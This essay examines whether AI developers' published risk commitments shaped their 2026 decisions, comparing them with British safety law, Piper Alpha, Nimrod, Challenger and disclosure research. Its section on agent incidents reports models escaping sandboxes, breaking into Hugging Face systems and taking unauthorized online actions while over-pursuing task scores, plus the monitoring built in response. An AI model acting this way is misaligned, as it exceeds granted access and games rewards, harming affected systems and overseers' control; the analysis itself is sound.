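OpenAI also acted on a danger it could not rule out when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026. Its framework had promised a halt at the Critical level. Chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

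Anthropic was better prepared than OpenAI. It had published a plan for its safeguards before it needed them. OpenAI had no such plan for a Critical model, and its delay was partly a result of not having done that work earlier.

The Hugging Face incident and the need to keep staff are both rival explanations for OpenAI's caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people with safety backgrounds. If Freedman is right, the framework may still have mattered indirectly, because staff deciding whether to resign can compare their employer's conduct with a written promise.

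### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping risk at an acceptable level, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3 of the policy, adopted on 24 February, removed that language. No model had yet required Anthropic to choose between pausing and breaking the commitment.

Critics charge that Anthropic won trust with a promise and withdrew it when keeping it was about to become burdensome. The timing gives this some support. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped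 both the threshold and the obligation, and kept a higher threshold at which AI doubles the rate of progress. Losing the obligation mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic had already written a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that covered similar material.

Anthropic had previously loosened rules that it found awkward. In its first review of the policy, in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety buffer the policy required, and the new version explained that its methods could not yet make the confident predictions such a buffer needs. Anthropic reported these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. The first policy of its kind was bound to contain rules that worked badly,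 but when a company edits the rules it has to obey, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is fixing a bad rule or backing away from a commitment.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was never unconditional, since, as GovAI points out, a footnote had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. Someone who relied on the 2023 text therefore has a stronger complaint than someone who read the 2024 footnote. But few people base their plans on footnotes, and Anthropic did not correct the common belief that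 it had bound itself.

Another point in the defence is that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it after finding that a rival was moving ahead without safeguards. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the starting standard then stays in force.

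Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, take a middle view. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after considering what else Anthropic could have done:

1. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.
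3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer other measures in exchange.

Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think an honest policy is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely, but they still believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, because admitting such a risk in a report and justifying the launch will cause much less alarm than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

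One of the new measures could partly replace the old constraint. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its marginal risk is low, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Executives who cite careless rivals as a reason to launch must therefore persuade both bodies. Williams and Freund wanted more commitments like this, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals.

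Anthropic does not seem to have strictly broken its promise, since nobody has shown that it released a model while the old text forbade it. But the episode is still evidence that written limits are weak. In the earlier worked example, the developer could rewrite its limit to 1 in 4,000 and launch on schedule. Anthropic changed its limit at an earlier stage, before any test result had clearly crossed the old one, and gave its reasons publicly. It lost some credibility by doing so. The main alternative explanation for the timing is commercial, because the change let Anthropic avoid a possible pause that Karnofsky thought could last for years.

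In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The sentence doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, since a company always has that freedom, but Anthropic did pause later in the year.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Also in April, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. It was the most capable model Anthropic had announced.

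Less than two months after rewriting its policy in February, Anthropic held back its best model, largely because of how well it could hack. No published limit required this. Hacking had never been a formal category in the policy, only an ability "under active assessment", and the rewrite removed even that reference. GovAI suggests the company may have concluded that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

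Anthropic gave up revenue from everyone outside the programme. It has not published a figure, and the loss may have been smaller than it looks. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. A model supposedly too dangerous to sell also attracts publicity, and selling it freely might have led to lawsuits after the first big attack. Each of these motives would lead to the same decision as a sincere concern for safety.

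The restriction on this line of models was temporary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, among the models available to the public. Defenders therefore had about seven months between the first restricted model and that release. A few of Anthropic's contractors also got around the restriction while it was in place.

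The case makes the others harder to interpret. If Anthropic will restrict a model when no rule requires it to, it might also have imposed a restriction that matches a rule even if the rule had not existed.

### Why Anthropic did not release "Model 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. OpenAI was slowing Astra over its cyber abilities at the time, so it was natural to assume that Anthropic was holding Model 2 back for similar reasons.

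Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them. This explanation is credible because the company had a strong incentive to claim credit for restraint and did not. By this account, Anthropic gave up little by not releasing Model 2, and no statement about risk led to that decision.

Although Anthropic kept Model 2 off the market, its staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A misaligned model could do harm in all of these roles even with no outside customers.

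The published policy probably did have one effect here. It requires Anthropic's risk reports to cover models used only inside the company if those models could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and without that rule outsiders might never have heard of Model 2.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents that summer led to more changes than any published limit had. During an internal test, several of OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to real systems, but they did not technically escape. In one case, an outside firm had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized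 actions online. Anthropic's models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of the tests.

Sources count Anthropic's incidents differently. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) counts two reported in late July, including the British one. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) counts three that Anthropic disclosed in July and treats the British one separately. Neither count includes the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

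The British institute itself reported the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic overlooked its own January case for about seven months, so it could not consider that case in its February rating.

Both companies concluded that their models had tried too hard to complete their assigned tasks. According to Nolan, Anthropic found "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in, described OpenAI's agents as seeking a higher score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating.

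| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Paused some for two weeks | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks; some was still paused in September |
| Cyber tests of unreleased models | Tightened isolation and monitoring | Paused outside tests, and briefly its own |
| New monitoring | Alerts staff within 30 minutes, and pauses the work automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time | Blocks actions that look like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
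| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, among others | METR |

Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job, which gave it some incentive to finish the security work. The transfers began in April, so the July incidents cannot have caused all of them.

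Anthropic was more cautious that summer than its August statement suggested. On 14 August it said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents, so part of its training was probably on hold when it made the August statement. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned a general halt.

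Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had criticized its 2025 framework, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Outsiders also have nothing to check in an ad hoc pause, because the company alone decides when it has done enough.

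### The training delay of November 2026

After the summer's pauses, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wrote that next time the companies should slow down before anything went wrong. Anthropic says it has now done so. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun to do this.

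Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a statement reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

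The announcement came with other measures, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and some launches slipped as a result.
- More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security work. Dozens had moved in the previous months.
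- Each new frontier model will have to wait 14 days before Anthropic's researchers can use it to make later models more capable.
- The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The transfers probably set Anthropic back the most, because they take senior people away from the work that keeps it ahead. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he says in a footnote, which Rojas quotes, that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

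Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay itself will achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports their model's median estimate that the six-week delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although they suspect this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the difference comes from research that continues during the delay. If staff find better training methods in December, the run that starts in January will use them and produce a better model than the run that would have started in November.

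The waiting period may matter more, if it lasts. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days after every advance would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

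These estimates concern when dangerous abilities arrive, but Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment. If six weeks of work make the weights much harder to steal, the risk from that model falls even if it is only three days late. Whether this happens depends on what the staff achieve by January, and Anthropic has not said what standard they have to meet.

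One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested a rival explanation for the pause, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have moved its computers to the later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, but the transfer of more than 100 people counts against it, since a routine gap between training runs would not require one. Another reader thought a sham pause unlikely because someone inside would probably expose it.

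Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race at the time of the September essay, and an industry-wide slowdown would suit the company in front. Slowing down alone would not, but announcing that it will do so strengthens the company's case for a law that binds everyone, which Amodei requested in the same essay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days before the announcement, and they rose 15.9% on the day it was made, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

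The published policy may also have influenced the delay. Constantin notes that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The policy's conditional promises about delaying apply once a model crosses that threshold, so someone who took the policy seriously would expect roughly this kind of delay soon afterwards. But Amodei's passage on the delay refers to a higher standard the company had recently adopted and does not mention the threshold. If he had written that staff checked the January plan against the policy and found that the plan did not comply, this would be the best evidence so far that a published limit had stopped a training run.

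### What the public record leaves out

| Decision | Stated beforehand | Cost to the company | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Policy required them above a threshold | Engineering, computing power, blocked customers | Fear of the consequences of an attack |
| Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause, February 2026 | Keep risk acceptable or pause, with an escape clause | Some loss of trust | Avoiding a long and expensive pause |
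| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No limit on hacking | Lost sales, amount unknown | Scarce computing power, publicity, liability |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, summer 2026 | OpenAI promised a halt at Critical; Anthropic's promises depended on rivals | Weeks of some training | The incidents themselves |
| Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal, August 2026 | No limit required it | Probably little | Routine experiment, by Anthropic's own account |
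| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Halt development at Critical | Delayed training runs | Hugging Face incident, pressure from staff |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Call to slow down; conditional promises in the policy | At least six weeks, and the work of over 100 staff | Normal training cycle, lobbying for a law |

The table contains only what companies chose to disclose or expected to become public. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. A company has much more reason to announce the sacrifices it made than the ones it declined to make. Amodei also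 describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so a public sacrifice can offset some of the loss by helping the company hire.

Omissions can also hide a limit's successes. If a manager drops a risky feature early because it would obviously fail the safety review, the company has no delay to announce. If one company's limit changes 3 of every 100 decisions and another's changes 30, but each company announces 3, the two limits would look equally effective from outside.

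Even a complete record would not show what the same company would have decided without the statement. The nearest substitute is to compare Anthropic before and after February 2026, when it dropped policy language implying that it would pause. It announced no pause while that language was in place, then paused some of its training in the summer and postponed a major run in November. The promise may have done nothing, or even discouraged caution by making a pause look like an admission that the risk was unacceptable, but the models also became far more capable during those months and attacked real systems, and either change could explain the new caution.

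Comparing companies avoids part of that difficulty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a rule that called for a halt at a stated level of ability, while Anthropic had only promises that depended on its rivals. After similar incidents, both paused some reinforcement learning for weeks, added automatic monitoring and invited METR in. That they responded so similarly despite their different commitments suggests that the incidents influenced them more than the written commitments did. But the two companies were also watching each other, and Anthropic disclosed its pauses only after OpenAI had announced one, so OpenAI's rule may have affected what Anthropic did or was willing to reveal.

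## Evidence from other industries and from experiments on disclosure

AI companies have made only a few recorded decisions about residual risk, and nearly all of them have more than one plausible cause. For decades, other industries have written down the risks they accept. Investigators have had time to find out what went wrong, and researchers have sometimes compared organizations that had to disclose something with similar ones that did not.

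### Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule

A British employer that has brought a risk below an official limit must still keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that the employer may stop when further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk.

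In a hypothetical factory, 100 workers each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying at work in any year. A new machine guard would halve that risk, saving an expected 0.2 lives over 20 years. If the employer values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. A guard costing £600,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would probably have to install it anyway, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The employer could refuse to install the guard if it cost £20 million.

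Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also puts the burden of proof on the employer. An employer accused of breaking the duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Harold Walker, a minister, defended this in a written answer in Hansard (*HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*), arguing that defendants will already have considered what they could do to protect people, since the law requires them to. At an AI company, the burden of proof usually falls on the employee who thinks a safeguard is missing.

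HSE divides risks of death into three bands:

| Band | One person's chance of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | Reduce it as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
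| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the employer must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

A risk is "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it in return for some benefit, even though some people may not accept it, as long as somebody is controlling it properly.

An individual's chance of death is a poor measure of catastrophe. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills a million people in a country of 70 million. Each resident's chance of dying is then about 1 in 700,000 per year, close to the band HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, where it considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths,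 an accident that killed 5,000 people would have to be rarer than 1 in 500,000 per year. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk. OpenAI has not published a maximum tolerable frequency for the severe harm its framework covers.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", although people who want AI developers to adopt numerical limits often point to industries like these. In 1999/2000 about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE expects employers to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimate, so most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from good practice and from having to justify doing no more, with the limits as a backstop. AI developers have much less settled good practice, so a numerical limit would have to provide more of that pressure.

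### Whether the duty changed what oil companies did

The best evidence on conduct comes from the North Sea. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, Britain required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case showing that it had made the risk of a major accident as low as reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive had accepted.

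HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) includes an Aberdeen University survey of managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen Report as the main influence. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster had more effect than either the regulations or the report. Similarly, the agent incidents of 2026 may have had more effect than any AI company's framework. Managers complained about paperwork, but most supported the idea of a safety case. Complying had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

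HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after the operator had committed to a major programme of improvements. The average risk to an individual worker fell by about 70%, according to an estimate based on operators' own figures. The operators needed HSE's approval, so they had a reason to produce figures that showed progress.

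Later evidence relies less on the companies' estimates. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, found that leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions, declined between 1995 and 2011 even after allowing for factors such as the age, type and location of the installation. The data start after the regulations came in, so the study cannot compare the new regime with the old one. The decline was also uneven. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes a plan to cut serious leaks from 113 a year to 60, followed by a rise as equipment aged and operators looked for savings.

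All this evidence supports the forcing-function prediction, but the pressure came from a regulator that could close a platform, whereas an AI company that misses its own standard can rewrite it.

In the nuclear industry, the same duty may have changed conduct too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed the industry's rules for the government, concluded in its interim report that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion, expense and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The taskforce also wanted safety cases to serve operators again instead of being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The government is adopting all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's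 *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. One of them would replace the test of gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, as Burges Salmon, the law firm that proposed the wording, explains in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. Britain is softening a rule that some would like AI developers to copy, although much of the case against it rests on the opinions of companies and others who work under it.

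### Nimrod and the aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

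The Nimrod did have a safety case, finished the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It failed in stages:

1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft.
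2. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open.
3. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The Ministry of Defence team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fatal one "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown safely for 30 years. But 30 years without a disaster are still compatible with an almost 10% chance of one each year, and the record was becoming a worse guide as the aircraft aged. AI developers have far shorter records, and Anthropic's February argument about misalignment rested partly on the absence of dangerous aims in earlier models.

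Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part in writing its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. This is a nearly pure example of decoupling, since one group produced the document while another flew the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also argued that such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. If he is right, a bad safety case is worse than none, because people who know that nobody has checked a hazard may watch for it themselves.

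Auditors might not have caught the problem. Haddon-Cave found that they tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was right, and an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made the same criticism. The annual audits in Illinois could easily have the same weakness.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence later reviewed that idea and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues. A later military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the safety case and requires a designated senior duty holder to confirm that the residual risk is tolerable and as low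 as reasonably practicable.

His advice about operators applies well to AI because it does not depend on accident statistics. Anthropic wrote its February risk report in-house but overlooked the platforms where contractors used its models without biological filters. Someone who ran those platforms might have noticed the omission. AI companies also have a smaller version of the "Open" hazard problem. An outsider who reads that a risk is "low" cannot tell how many questions the assessors left unanswered, so it would help to publish a list of those questions with the rating.

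### How NASA came to accept the damage on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Haddon-Cave draws a parallel between this accident and the Nimrod, but Challenger's engineers had known about the defect for years and had discussed it at length.

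The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed those discussions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned about a twentieth of an inch off one of them. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and found that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal. They recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and when it happened again, it was within the range they had already accepted.

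Each decision widened the range of damage that seemed normal. In January 1985, after a cold launch, soot got past the first ring in one joint. That April, the first ring in another joint failed completely and gas damaged the second. NASA then formally restricted further launches, but waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

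On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had launched in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights and found a much clearer link between cold and damage. The rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

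Vaughan found that managers in the Challenger case had mostly followed the rules, including NASA's formal procedure for documenting a residual risk and the reasons for accepting it. The usual explanation had been that they broke the rules under pressure. Her finding makes Challenger the strongest historical case for the permission prediction. People argued seriously about the paperwork, but once they had accepted the risk in writing, anyone who wanted to stop had to show that something had changed.

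The effort to fix the joint continued despite this permission. Thiokol set up a team to work on it in 1985, and one of the company's engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that July that a failure could kill people. The shuttle kept flying while the team worked. An AI company could likewise fund research on a known weakness while it keeps releasing models that have it. Evidence that safety work continued would therefore not be enough to rule out the permission effect.

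Ratings at NASA also depended on who gave them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. An AI company that publishes a single rating after an internal dispute, as Anthropic did in August, hides this kind of disagreement.

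After their models attacked real systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and Anthropic raised its rating. This is an encouraging difference from NASA, since normalization would have meant treating each new incident as normal model behavior. Nimrod and Challenger are famous because they ended in disaster, but organizations routinely sign off residual risks without one. The two cases therefore show how written acceptance can fail, but not how often it does.

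### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Experiments can separate the effect of a disclosure from other influences in an organization. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports the best-known one. Some students, the estimators, estimated the value of the coins in several jars after seeing each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could look closely at the jars and then sent the estimators a suggestion.

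The estimators earned more if they were accurate. The researchers varied how they paid the advisers and whether they told the estimators about it:

| Advisers' pay | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewarded high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewarded high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

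Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers inflated their suggestions by about $4 more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The estimators trusted them less, but not enough to offset the increase, so their estimates were still higher than those of people who had no warning.

Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they hear, and because they feel that a warning entitles them to put their own interests first (the permission effect). In 2011 the same researchers reported similar results with estimates of house prices, and found that people judged biased advice less harshly when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

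In later experiments, the effect reversed under some conditions. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure can also reduce bias when it reminds advisers of a professional duty to put the client first.

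Disclosure may therefore do good when people can remove the problem, and harm when they can only announce it. Anthropic could switch on its missing biological filters and had a reason to do so before publishing anything about them. It cannot soon protect its weights from the most capable state hackers, so after admitting that weakness it can do little except carry on or stop.

These experiments are only loosely analogous to residual-risk statements. The advisers in Cain's research disclosed a conflict of interest rather than a danger. They were students who dealt briefly with strangers and had no reputation to lose, whereas AI companies publish repeated reports that readers compare. None of the experiments tested AI staff or managers, or wording such as "very low but not negligible". AIWI's planned survey of AI employees covers raising concerns rather than the effect of risk statements on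 decisions.

### What organizations did after they had to disclose

Studies of real organizations are more encouraging. From the late 1990s, American law required larger water utilities to mail their customers an annual report on contaminants. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) used data from 1990 to 2003 on 517 Massachusetts utilities to compare those that had to mail reports with those that did not. They estimated that the requirement reduced total violations of drinking-water rules by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

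Mine safety offers an even closer parallel. A 2010 law required mine owners that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law changed only where investors would see them. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with other owners' mines. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while labour productivity fell by just under 1%. The small drop in productivity suggests that the companies actually changed how they worked.

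The results are less clear for toxic chemicals. American factories have had to report their releases publicly since the late 1980s, and reported releases had fallen by almost half by 1999. But factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. Bennear (2008) calculated that up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts might reflect factories that had dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting. Critics expect a similar distortion at AI companies when a model is close to a capability threshold.

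The evidence is weaker for lists of business risks, like the 93 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. US companies have had to include such lists in their annual reports since 2005. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that investors took notice, so the lists are not pure boilerplate. But the researchers did not measure whether managers then reduced the risks.

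Water utilities and mines had to publish counts of past events, which readers could compare across organizations and over time. A risk rating such as "low" is a forecast on the developer's own scale. The mine study therefore gives more reason to expect an effect from standardized reports of AI incidents than from ratings, especially now that Anthropic has shareholders who will read the reports.

### What AI developers would need to borrow

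A limit on accident rates is useful only if somebody can count accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Engineers can work towards this limit because parts fail often enough for them to measure how often it happens. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes.

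Britain has regulated some hazards without good failure statistics. For many dangerous chemicals, nobody knows how many deaths a given level of exposure causes. The Health and Safety Executive described a system of maximum exposure limits for substances with serious effects and no known safe level. The regulator set each limit at what was reasonably practicable in the job where control was hardest, and employers then had to reduce exposure below it if they reasonably could. An AI regulator could set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks based on what good classifiers achieve, without first estimating the chance of an attack. It would have to revise the limit often because attackers adapt.

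That would require a regulator with enough expertise to know what is practicable. The offshore rules relied on inspectors who could demand improvements before accepting a safety case, whereas AI companies mostly judge their own safeguards.

The pace of change is another obstacle. Offshore operators originally had to resubmit their safety cases every three years, but an AI company replaces its models several times in that period. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have added to the difficulty by borrowing only the last part of the method. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through their decisions throughout its design, and they also run tests such as firing birds into it. Safety cases for AI tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. If developers leave out most of what engineers do, the success of safety cases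 in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues would bring AI safety cases closer to the engineering method, because staff could still change the model while writing the safety argument.
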